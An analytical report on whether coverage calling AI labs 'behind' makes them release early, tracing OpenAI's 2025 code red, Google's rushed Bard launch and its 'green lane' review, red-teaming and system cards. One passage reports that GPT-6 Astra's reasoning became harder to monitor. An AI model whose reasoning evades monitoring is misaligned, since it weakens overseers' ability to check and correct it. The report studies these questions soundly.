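# Does press coverage of AI labs as falling behind make them release early?

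## What is the claim, and what does a release involve?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic develop large AI models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and release new ones every few months. Before a release, staff and outside experts test the model for faults and dangers. The company mostly decides how long to test and when to make the model public. Since ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, journalists have written about these companies as if they were in a race, and have described first Google and later OpenAI as falling behind. In this report, "lagging coverage" means news reports or commentary that describe a company as behind its rivals in AI. A release sometimes follows soon after such coverage, and the claim is that the coverage made the company release earlier than it otherwise would have.

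On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", an internal emergency order to move staff and computing power to ChatGPT. Ten days later the company released a new model, GPT-5.2. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) presented the launch as a reply to doubters, though an OpenAI executive denied that the code red had set the date. Finding out whether talk of falling behind brought the model out sooner means estimating a counterfactual date, the day the product would have come out without the coverage or without a rival's launch. Nobody outside the company can observe that date, and people inside may disagree about it.

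### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that press coverage hurries AI companies can mean that it makes them announce products earlier, release them earlier, or test them less. A company can do any one of these without the other two.

An announcement tells the public that a product exists or is coming. It requires little more than a stage and a demonstration, so a company under pressure can easily move it. Apple showed its Apple Intelligence features in June 2024, when some of them were still up to a year away, according to Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream*. To show that coverage moved an announcement, we would want to know when the company first planned the event and whether it had intended to make the announcement later.

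A product is released on the day that people other than the company's staff and chosen testers can first use it. The best evidence of an early release is a record that the company set a date before the coverage appeared and then moved it earlier. The length of time the company had worked on the model is weak evidence, because a team can spend many months on a model and still rush the last two weeks.

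Checking the claim about testing requires a record of which tests the company planned, which it ran, and how many days the testers had, compared with earlier models of similar ability. An early release date is weak evidence that the company cut testing. A company can gain time by moving people off other projects, as OpenAI did in December 2025 when it delayed its advertising plans, and still test for as long as before. It can also keep its original date but test less, if training runs late and nobody is willing to delay the launch. The claim about testing matters most for safety, because a fault missed for lack of testing reaches users, while an early announcement may only embarrass the company.

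### From trained model to public product

The usual order is training, pre-release testing, internal approval, announcement, limited release and general release, though the stages overlap a good deal. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a useful example because the company wrote about several of these stages.

Developers first train a model on a very large body of data, then adjust its behavior, partly by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). There is no clear point at which a model is finished, because developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and can test or ship one while they go on training its successor. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated two days before the release, describes restarting a large training run for future versions of the same model. A company in a hurry can therefore save time at this stage by shipping an earlier, weaker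 checkpoint or by adding staff and computing power.

Pre-release testing comes next, though much of it starts during training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for the gravest dangers. The rules cover "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under them, OpenAI tracks a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in speeding up AI research itself. Every covered model goes through automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can order what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies, consultations with experts or trials by outside evaluators. The company says it relies on automated tests partly because it now launches models more often. This automation makes the claim about testing harder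 to check, because a shorter testing period may not mean less testing if machines do in hours what once took people weeks.

These rules leave out ordinary failures. For example, Google's AI summaries told people to eat glue and rocks (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*), and no company's framework for mass casualties would have caught that. Companies check for such faults separately, and they can cut those checks short while following every rule about catastrophe.

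Red-teaming is testing in which people try to make a model misbehave or help with harm. For GPT-4, OpenAI hired about 50 academics and experts, who probed the model over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got it to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). In an account of its safety policies for a British government summit, Microsoft (2023) explained that red-teaming has to be repeated because a model's answers vary, so a request that fails once may succeed on the fifth attempt, and because faults absent from the bare model may appear once engineers build it into a product. After red-teaming finds faults, systematic measurement is needed to establish how often they occur.

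Red-teaming also has no natural end, because another week of it may always turn up another fault. Somebody has to decide when to stop, and can do so simply because of a deadline. This makes red-teaming an obvious step to shorten, but it's hard to prove that anyone has shortened it. Even a careful company may still be red-teaming very late. Two days before Astra's release, for example, OpenAI was running a new wave of red-teaming with automated attackers.

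After testing, a model needs internal approval before release. Under the OpenAI framework, staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, a second report must describe the safeguards, and the group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator forms an “independent” safety board* reported that the committee can hold back a launch. The chapters on testing and safeguards set no minimum number of days, so the company can shorten the schedule without breaking a rule.

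The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Being described as behind is not enough to allow an adjustment under this clause.

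GPT-4 and several other OpenAI models also had to pass the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. Microsoft said the board's procedures dated from 2021. The companies agreed on levels of ability that would require a review before a model was first released or used in a new product. Their teams prepared files for the board on the risks they had found and what they had done about them. Microsoft then reviewed its own finished products separately.

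Such a board can delay only the models submitted to it. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarized in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. AI Directory reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her a new model did not need the board's review. Skipping a review saves more time than rushing it, and leaves outsiders with no review to examine.

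The announcement can fall almost anywhere in this sequence. OpenAI told the public about Astra's abilities and safeguards on September 1 and opened the model to users on September 3. Other companies have left months between announcing a model and releasing it.

A company may also release a model in steps. A limited release is open only to some users, such as people on a waiting list, paying customers or trusted partners. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. It gave the general public Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block work in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity, and gave a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Before the release, the company tested Fable 5 with internal evaluations, internal red-teaming and attacks by outside testers, its head of product management told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level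 model for general use*, 2026).

A limited release is hard to interpret as evidence of haste. A company can open a product to a few people early because it wants to be seen to have one, or because a small group will expose faults before they reach millions, which is how Microsoft described its staged launch of Bing chat. Both motives may apply, and the release date alone doesn't show which ones a company had. A general release isn't always final either, as Anthropic later had to redeploy Fable 5 and updated its safeguards.

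With a major release, the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports how it tested the model and what it found. The card for Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, and Fortune (2026) described a backlash over a single paragraph deep inside it. Developers sometimes report unfavorable findings, as when OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Within three weeks, OpenAI had corrected a set of health scores in that card after finding a misconfigured test. A system card is the best public record of which tests a company ran, but the company writes it, and the results do not show how long the testers had or what they would have done with more time. Some of this documentation is now legally required, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework to match its practices to Californian and European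 requirements.

### Four pressures that arrive together

When the press describes a lab as falling behind, a rival has usually just launched a good product, users are leaving or might leave, and investors are worried. All of this was present around OpenAI's code red. Google had released its Gemini 3 model two weeks earlier and put it into its search engine on the first day. Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users, while the code red memo came amid a decline in ChatGPT's traffic, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. OpenAI was also counting on raising another $100 billion, as Goldman noted in an article that was itself part of the coverage. ChatGPT still had 800 million weekly users at the time, but people were worried about the trend.

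Any of these could make a chief executive hurry. The rival's product is the most troublesome here because it is a confounder, a third factor that causes both the coverage and the early release and so makes one look like the cause of the other. A rushed launch could follow every burst of coverage describing a lab as behind, even if executives ignored the press and reacted only to their competitors' products.

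Coverage can still influence a release indirectly. An investor may read that a company is slipping and call its chief executive, or a customer may read the same article and try the rival. The coverage has then contributed to the pressure, even if the executive can truthfully say that only investors and customers mattered. Coverage can also come after a company has reacted. Goldman's article appeared the day after Altman's memo and reported it, so it cannot have caused the code red, though earlier stories may have. Because a model takes months to build, an article published the week before a launch can have affected only the last few steps.

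### The episodes in order

These are the main events from November 2022 to autumn 2026, for orientation only:

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and Google responds with a code red of its own.
- February 2023: Google announces its chatbot Bard, and Microsoft opens Bing chat to a limited group.
- December 2023: Google introduces the first Gemini model.
- May 2024: OpenAI announces GPT-4o a day before Google's developer conference.
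- June 2024: Microsoft delays the broad release of Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent pictures of the user's screen, over privacy and security.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model, and OpenAI releases o3-mini before the month is out.
- April 2025: OpenAI releases its o3 model.
- November 2025: Google releases Gemini 3.
- December 2025: OpenAI declares its code red and releases GPT-5.2.
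- April 2026: Anthropic reveals Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a class of models it initially considers too dangerous for general release.
- June 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with added safeguards, to the public.
- September 3, 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after delaying parts of its development and release to strengthen safeguards.
- September 28, 2026: OpenAI holds back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the eve of its own developer conference, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted from its head of safety systems.

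The list leaves out launches that nobody connected with a race, so counting its entries would not show how often press coverage leads labs to rush releases.

Much of what the public knows about these decisions comes from unnamed employees or leaked memos. Later articles about Altman's code red memo, including Goldman's, relied on The Information's report of it, so ten articles about the memo may not be ten independent pieces of evidence. The statement that some OpenAI staff wanted more time for GPT-5.2 is anonymous. A leaked memo is good evidence of what a leader told the staff but weaker evidence of why, because leaders write memos to motivate people. Employees who asked for a delay and didn't get it may remember the process as more reckless than it was. Executives speaking on the record have an incentive to make it sound more careful, and few would tell reporters that a headline had made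 them ship early.

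## Who says a lab is behind, and who listens?

A reporter who describes an AI company as behind usually relies on a ranking, a sales figure or a source who says so. Many of the people who supply this evidence have a stake in whether the company looks behind, and some work for a competitor.

### Where the label comes from

Benchmarks are a convenient source for claims that a lab is behind. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score each model, and some organizations combine many benchmarks into a single index. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave it 166 on its index, two points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On the index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the same model scored 61, five points below Fable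 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Depending on the index, a reporter could have accurately written that OpenAI had taken the lead or that it was behind two rivals.

Small gaps on these indexes aren't very stable either. By late October, Fable 5.1 had risen to 166 on Epoch's index, and the rise was as large as the gap between it and Astra in September (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Companies also publish scores they choose themselves. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and listed tests on which it had done very well, such as the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 99.9%.

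On user-vote leaderboards, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The resulting ranking is easy to report, but it reflects what people like in a short exchange, which may not match what a model can do over a day's work.

What a company could do about being called behind depends on the measure. If it trails on a benchmark, releasing the same model sooner won't help. But some commentators judge companies by what they have shipped. On February 7, 2023, the technology blogger Gruber (2023) wrote that "shipping talks and bullshit walks", because Microsoft was opening its new Bing search engine to real people, though most could only join a waiting list at the time, and Google was not yet doing so with its chatbot, Bard. A company can answer that criticism by releasing something, so this kind of coverage is the most likely to reward an early release.

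Financial analysts write for investors, but reporters quote them. After Bard made a factual error in a promotional video that same week, Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush called it a "black eye" for Google and wrote that Wall Street was now worried about the company's AI efforts. Alphabet's shares fell, and Mollman (2023), in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, wrote that the fall added to the impression that Google was losing ground.

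People who have left a company can speak more freely than those who stay, though they often have a new employer to promote. David Ha, a researcher who had recently left Google for the start-up behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, tweeted that Google had to "get their act together and start shipping". Nick Frosst, a former Google researcher who co-founded the start-up Cohere, told The Washington Post he wasn't surprised that smaller companies were leading. Current employees who want to move faster can tell a reporter that approvals take too long, and those who want more caution can say that a model needs more time, as unnamed OpenAI staff did over GPT-5.2. Either leak can lead to a story about a company struggling to keep up.

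### "We made them dance"

Rivals' executives have the plainest motive for saying a lab is behind. Microsoft brought nearly 100 journalists and analysts to its headquarters for the launch of the new Bing on February 7, 2023 (Oreskovic, 2023, *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered search*). In an interview with The Verge, a technology news site, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped it would come out and show that it could dance. He added, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*).

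Four months later, Bloomberg asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the remark. "I think he said it so that you would ask me this question," Pichai replied, and called it "all part of the game", according to Pastis (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai*. He had given The Verge much the same answer in May, and his interviewer said he was pretty sure Pichai was right, according to an unofficial copy of the transcript, Daily Dose Tech News' *Google’s Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023). Pichai was still answering the question for Bloomberg in 2024, The American Bazaar reported. On a later podcast, he joked that only one of his rivals had invited him to a dance, according to New India Abroad.

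Microsoft supplied a line that reporters repeated to Google's chief executive for more than a year. Companies help shape the coverage that puts pressure on their competitors, so it is hard to separate the effects of press coverage and competition. A count of articles from February 2023 that described Google as lagging would partly measure Microsoft's publicity.

Pichai was guessing at Nadella's motive, and he had good reason to make the remark look like a publicity stunt. The exchange shows that the remark reached him, but not that it changed a release date. Google had announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event, so the remark can't have prompted that announcement. Pichai told The Verge that work on Google's AI search had begun in 2022 and that the rest was "noise" to him, though one would expect a chief executive to say that.

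### How coverage could reach a release decision

Investors are the most obvious route. A bad story can lower a listed company's share price within hours, and it may hurt a private company when it next raises money. OpenAI was raising money in October 2026, when it told investors it expected annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). By December commentators were writing about a "down-round trap", a phrase used in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than in the previous sale.

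If pressure from investors changed a release date, we might find an investor's email quoting an article, or a fundraising timetable with a product launch marked on it. It would also be suggestive if a company moved a launch to just before an earnings call or the close of a funding round. A fall in the share price would show how investors reacted, but not whether the company changed its plans.

Directors would leave more formal records, such as minutes, press cuttings in the board's papers, or the record of a special meeting held a few days after a damaging story. Outsiders rarely see these unless a lawsuit brings them out, so there is little public evidence on whether press coverage influences boards. Directors also receive sales figures from management, so a board that demanded speed after a week of bad headlines may have been reacting to those figures instead. We could tell only from the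 wording of the demand.

Coverage may also make it harder to hire or keep people. Researchers who left Google in or shortly before 2022 founded several language-model companies, including Character.AI and Adept. Evidence of this effect would include exit interviews, the share of job offers that candidates accept, retention payments, and messages in which managers reassure staff about a particular article. But candidates can also tell a company directly that it is losing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down, according to a Fortune headline of December 1, 2026. This pressure doesn't always favor speed, since some researchers would rather leave a company they think is rushing.

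Customers who read that a lab is behind can compare rival products themselves, often for free, so an article is only one possible reason for switching. Sales staff might record that a client mentioned the coverage, but better evidence of its influence would be a rise in cancellations just after a prominent story, in a week when no competitor launched anything.

Finally, companies compete for attention on the day they launch. In the first three days of September 2026, Artificial Analysis published assessments of new models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI. A company that doesn't want to share the news with three others may move its launch forward by a day or two. The evidence would be invitations reissued with an earlier date, changed embargo times for reporters, or a launch post drafted for later in the week. Competition for attention is unlikely to move a release by months, but two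 days can matter if testers are still working. It can also move a release when no one has reported that the company is behind, because a company in the lead wants attention too.

### What employees at Google and Meta described in January 2023

For a report published on January 27, 2023, The Washington Post interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta, some of them anonymously. The Post reported that the surge of attention around ChatGPT was creating pressure to move faster. One of the six said Meta employees had recently shared internal memos urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI. The report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, also repeated a New York Times report that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of possible harms.

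Some of this impatience was older than ChatGPT. For years, Google employees had been sending memos about adding chat to search, and some resented a safety process that they thought held products back for fear of bad publicity. Meta had released its own chatbot, Blenderbot, three months before ChatGPT. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called Blenderbot boring "because it was made safe". ChatGPT then gained more than a million users in five days, which gave people who had long wanted quicker approvals a much better argument.

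The employees mostly described the effect of attention to ChatGPT. A Meta engineer could see how many people were using it, and try it at home, without reading that Meta was behind. The Post did report commentary that meets or nearly meets the definition of lagging coverage. Influencers on Twitter predicted the end of Google search, and tech workers posted dozens of questions on Blind, an anonymous app, about whether Google could compete. Employees told the Post that engineers still at Google shared Ha's frustration. But the Post did not trace any memo or decision to such commentary. The memos themselves might settle the question, depending on whether their writers cited ChatGPT's user numbers or articles about their own company.

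Two of the outside experts the Post consulted gave explanations in which the press hardly matters. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, suggested that Google might now see chatbots as a threat to its core business and so be willing to take a risk. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, doubted that OpenAI's technology was better than Google's or Meta's. He thought OpenAI's advantage came from releasing its models and using people's reactions to improve them. If he was right, Google and Meta had a good reason to release sooner regardless of what journalists wrote about them.

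The report is decent evidence that a rival's visible success led employees to ask their companies to move faster, but weaker evidence that the companies did. A Meta research director told the Post that the company wanted efficient reviews but that making the right decisions came first, and a Google spokesperson said Google was still testing its technology internally. The Post did not cite any release date that either company had brought forward.

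### Was OpenAI behind Anthropic in 2026?

In 2026 many reporters described OpenAI as having to catch up. On August 18, Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* that OpenAI had taken in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, compared with $11.6 billion for Anthropic. It was the first quarter in which Anthropic's sales were higher, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). But on August 24, Kitson (2026) published *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, using data on American businesses' purchases from Ramp, a company that manages corporate cards and expenses.

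Coverage of OpenAI's developer conference on September 29 was similarly split. The Information ran Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up*, while Axios ran Scribner's (2026) *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*. That morning Axios had also published Mills's (2026) *Scoop*, which cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annualized revenue at almost $70 billion. Mills wrote that OpenAI had been catching up with Anthropic in sales to businesses. The story appeared at about 7:15 a.m. San Francisco time, and the keynote began at around 10, according to Willison's (2026) *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog*.

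On October 8, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that somebody had arrived at the $70 billion by adjusting OpenAI's figure upward to make it comparable with Anthropic's. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind. Accounts conflict on who produced the higher number. Dina reported that the Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors and The Information's source to a single investor's estimate. But according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a source told Reuters that OpenAI itself had signaled more than $50 billion. The timing suited OpenAI, but we can't infer from that who talked to Axios.

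The catch-up framing was right about revenue, even allowing for the accounting. Going from $50 billion to $70 billion is a 40% increase, and the same increase would bring OpenAI's second-quarter revenue to about $9.4 billion, still well short of $11.6 billion. This is a rough calculation, since partner sales may have made up a different share of revenue in the spring.

Usage gave a different picture. OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion users in its Japanese-language recap of the conference, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), although Wheatley had reported in August that ChatGPT's growth had stalled. In an August survey of businesses, 33% of the 162 companies that named a main platform for building AI agents chose OpenAI's and 11% chose Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The sample is small and covers one kind of product, but the result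 doesn't fit a simple story of OpenAI losing its business customers. On benchmarks, Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on one index and clearly behind it on another.

By December, OpenAI's revenue figures looked worse. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below what the company had hoped for, and that OpenAI was having trouble closing a funding round. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6.2, in the meantime, and sources told The Wall Street Journal that the model's disappointing debut was largely to blame for the weak sales. In this case, the release gave reporters another reason to describe the company as behind.

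## Did coverage make Google launch Bard early?

Google announced Bard 68 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and opened it to the public about six weeks later. Google had long kept this kind of product in-house, so its plans had changed. Journalists described Google as lagging during much of this time, but the company seems to have made its main decisions before most of that coverage appeared. Several of the best-known stories about Google's hurried response reported steps it had already taken.

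### December: the code red

On December 5, Carpenter (2022) asked in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution* whether Google should be worried. This early commentary only raised the possibility that Google was in trouble.

At a company-wide meeting in December, some Google employees were also concerned that the company was lagging even though it had similar technology, according to 9to5Google (2022), which was relaying a CNBC report. One employee asked whether keeping LaMDA, Google's conversational model, from the public had been a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. But he also said Google was looking to get such models into real products.

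The New York Times then reported that Google's leadership had declared a code red after ChatGPT came out. Hemmadi (2022) noted the report on December 21 in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*. The exact day of the code red isn't public. In March 2023 Pichai told a Times podcast, "I did not issue a code red", though he said other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. He confirmed that he had urged teams to move quickly, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*.

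Articles asking whether Google was in trouble may therefore have appeared up to about two weeks before the code red. But Google's executives could try ChatGPT from the first day. The employee who asked about LaMDA also knew what Google had already built, which most reporters could only guess at. We can't rule out that early articles added to the alarm, but the alarm is easy to explain without them.

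More than two years later, Wired interviewed over 50 current and former Google employees about this period. According to Quartz's summary of the interviews, Google gave a team under Sissie Hsiao, a vice president, 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Hsiao said the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". The summary doesn't include the start date, but any start in December would put the deadline between March 11 and April 10, and Bard opened to the public in March. A deadline for building a product isn't quite a release date, but if the account is right, Google decided soon after ChatGPT appeared roughly when Bard would be ready, and the bad press of January and February didn't noticeably change the schedule.

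### January: faster approvals

Pichai held meetings on AI strategy in December and asked Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. He also moved several teams to AI products. Google planned to unveil 20 of these AI products during 2023 and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023).

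In January The New York Times described an internal Google presentation on the "green lane" fast-track review. Under the plan, Google would push the employees who check AI products for fairness and ethical problems to approve them faster, find ways for product teams to do their own reviews, and "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. Altman, whose company stood to gain from looking more careful than Google, tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase".

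The Times article can't have prompted the green lane, because it described a document Google had already written. Earlier coverage could have contributed, but the Times presented the plan as a response to ChatGPT.

A faster review can mean less scrutiny or just less waiting. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former senior employee described a review system that ran on an online form. Reviewers had no deadline unless they were told that a product was about to launch, and a request could go to someone who was out of the office. Google could have saved weeks by fixing these delays, without dropping any tests. But letting teams review their own products removes an independent check, and accepting more risk lets through products that would previously have failed. It isn't publicly known whether Bard went through the green lane.

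On February 1, O'Brien (2023) reported in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* that Google was under growing pressure to compete. The headline fits the definition of lagging coverage. But one of the article's main pieces of evidence was an internal memo, first reported by CNBC, in which Google asked one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", so Google had made that request before the article appeared. The article also included a more favorable view of Google's position. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien that ChatGPT was too inaccurate, too out of date and too expensive to run to seriously threaten Google's search business.

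### Why announce Bard on a Monday?

On Thursday, February 2, Pichai told investors on the quarterly call of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that Google would make its language models available "in the coming weeks and months", starting with LaMDA, and that it had been preparing since early 2022 (transcript of Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2023). Revenue from search and related advertising had fallen by 2% from a year earlier, and operating income by 17%, so Pichai had good reason to offer investors something new regardless of press coverage of chatbots.

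Late the same day, Google alerted reporters to an event on search and AI in Paris the following Wednesday, February 8, according to Neowin's *Google is holding a surprise media event on search and AI*. Li (2023), in *Google hosting Search and AI event next week*, wrote that people had expected these announcements at I/O, Google's developer conference, and that the timing looked "greatly accelerated". I/O was rumored to be in May, which suggests that Google moved the announcement up by about three months. May is the best estimate we have of when Google would otherwise have announced Bard, but it was an outside expectation, and Google had not published a plan to announce Bard then.

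That same week, Microsoft invited guests to its Bing launch on Tuesday, February 7, on condition that they kept quiet about it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is holding a surprise event*. On Monday, February 6, Pichai announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023), opening it to "trusted testers" and promising wider access in the coming weeks. Microsoft made its event public minutes later, according to BGR's *Microsoft Announces Surprise Event For Tomorrow, One Day Before Google's AI Event* (2023). Its guests had received their invitations days before, and TechRadar's reporter was already on his way, so Microsoft had planned the event before Google's announcement, even though the timing made it look like a response.

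Google had already arranged an event for Wednesday, but it announced Bard on Monday, a day before Microsoft's event. This timing suggests that Google wanted to go first. We have no document showing that Google knew Microsoft's date, but Microsoft had invited many journalists, and rumors that it was adding ChatGPT to Bing were already in print, so it would be surprising if nobody at Google had heard. Microsoft may also have chosen Tuesday because of Google's Wednesday event. That depends partly on which company sent its invitations first, which is unclear from the public accounts.

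This is fairly good evidence that Google timed the announcement around a rival's event. It doesn't show that Google was reacting to articles already published, since articles about its supposed decline had been appearing for weeks and it could have announced Bard on any day. But Google may have been trying to prevent unfavorable coverage in the future. If it had stayed silent until Wednesday, Tuesday's stories would have been about Microsoft having an AI search engine and Google having nothing to show. This explanation fits the dates, but no one from Google has confirmed it.

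### The telescope error

The announcement went badly. In a short promotional video, a user asked Bard what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard said, among other things, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken the first such picture in 2004. Coulter and Bensinger report in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that Reuters pointed out the error on Wednesday, shortly before the Paris presentation, and that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

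They attributed the fall to the error and to a Paris event that "failed to dazzle". At the event, Google didn't explain how or when it would build Bard into its main search engine, and a presenter had forgotten the phone needed for a demonstration, according to Today's General Counsel's *Google Employees Call Rushed Announcement of Its Chat GTP Competitor “Un-Googlely”* (2023). So we can't attribute the whole $100 billion fall to Bard's wrong answer about a telescope.

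Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that Google had been scrambling for weeks to catch up and that this had caused both the rushed announcement and the mistake. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the error "highlights the importance of a rigorous testing process" and that the company was starting its trusted tester program that week, so Google announced Bard just as this stage of outside testing was beginning. Hsiao later called the error "an innocent mistake". But it was in an advertisement that somebody could have checked in a few minutes, so it's better evidence of hurried publicity than of hurried testing of the model.

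The share price also bears on whether investors, alarmed by the coverage, had pushed Google into announcing Bard. Alphabet's shares had risen 15% in 2023 before that Wednesday, according to Coulter and Bensinger. During those weeks, reporters were writing about the code red and the scramble to catch up. Share prices move for many reasons, and the stock had lost 40% of its value in 2022, so some investors may well have been complaining in private. But the large fall that people associate with Google being behind came after the announcement and can't have caused it.

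Staff soon complained about the launch. In one post on an internal message board, an employee told Pichai that the Bard launch and the company's recent layoffs "were rushed, botched, and myopic". Another post read, "Rushing Bard to market in a panic validated the market’s fear about us". CNBC reported these posts, and Android Authority's *Google employees are apparently very unhappy with Bard and Sundar Pichai* (2023) relayed them on February 10. The company's shares had fallen by then, and people tend to judge a decision more harshly once it has gone wrong. Google and its parent had also just cut about 12,000 jobs, so not all of the anger was about Bard.

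*Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that at another company-wide meeting on March 2, an employee complained that the demonstration had been demoralizing, had hurt the stock and had "invited massive media coverage". Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied that "Bard has not launched" and that Google was still testing it, which was correct because only chosen testers had access. Another employee called the launch of AI products a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", and Pichai disagreed. The first employee was worried about press coverage, but the announcement itself had caused that coverage.

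### What Google's reviewers found before the release

Bard opened to the public later that month. Pichai warned at the time that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). A Bloomberg investigation published in April found that many people inside Google had given much stronger warnings. It drew on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former employees, and Insurance Journal reprinted it as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

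In February, a Google employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong. Shortly before the release, Google asked employees to try the chatbot, and one called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

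Bloomberg also reported that Google had changed its standard for approving products, which it scores in several categories to measure whether they are ready for the public. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Products would still need to score 100% on child safety, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Employees said that Google's leaders had also decided the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment".

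The most serious allegation, from people familiar with the matter, is that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and passed the analysis on to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead with "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and suitable disclaimers. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that worked on it.

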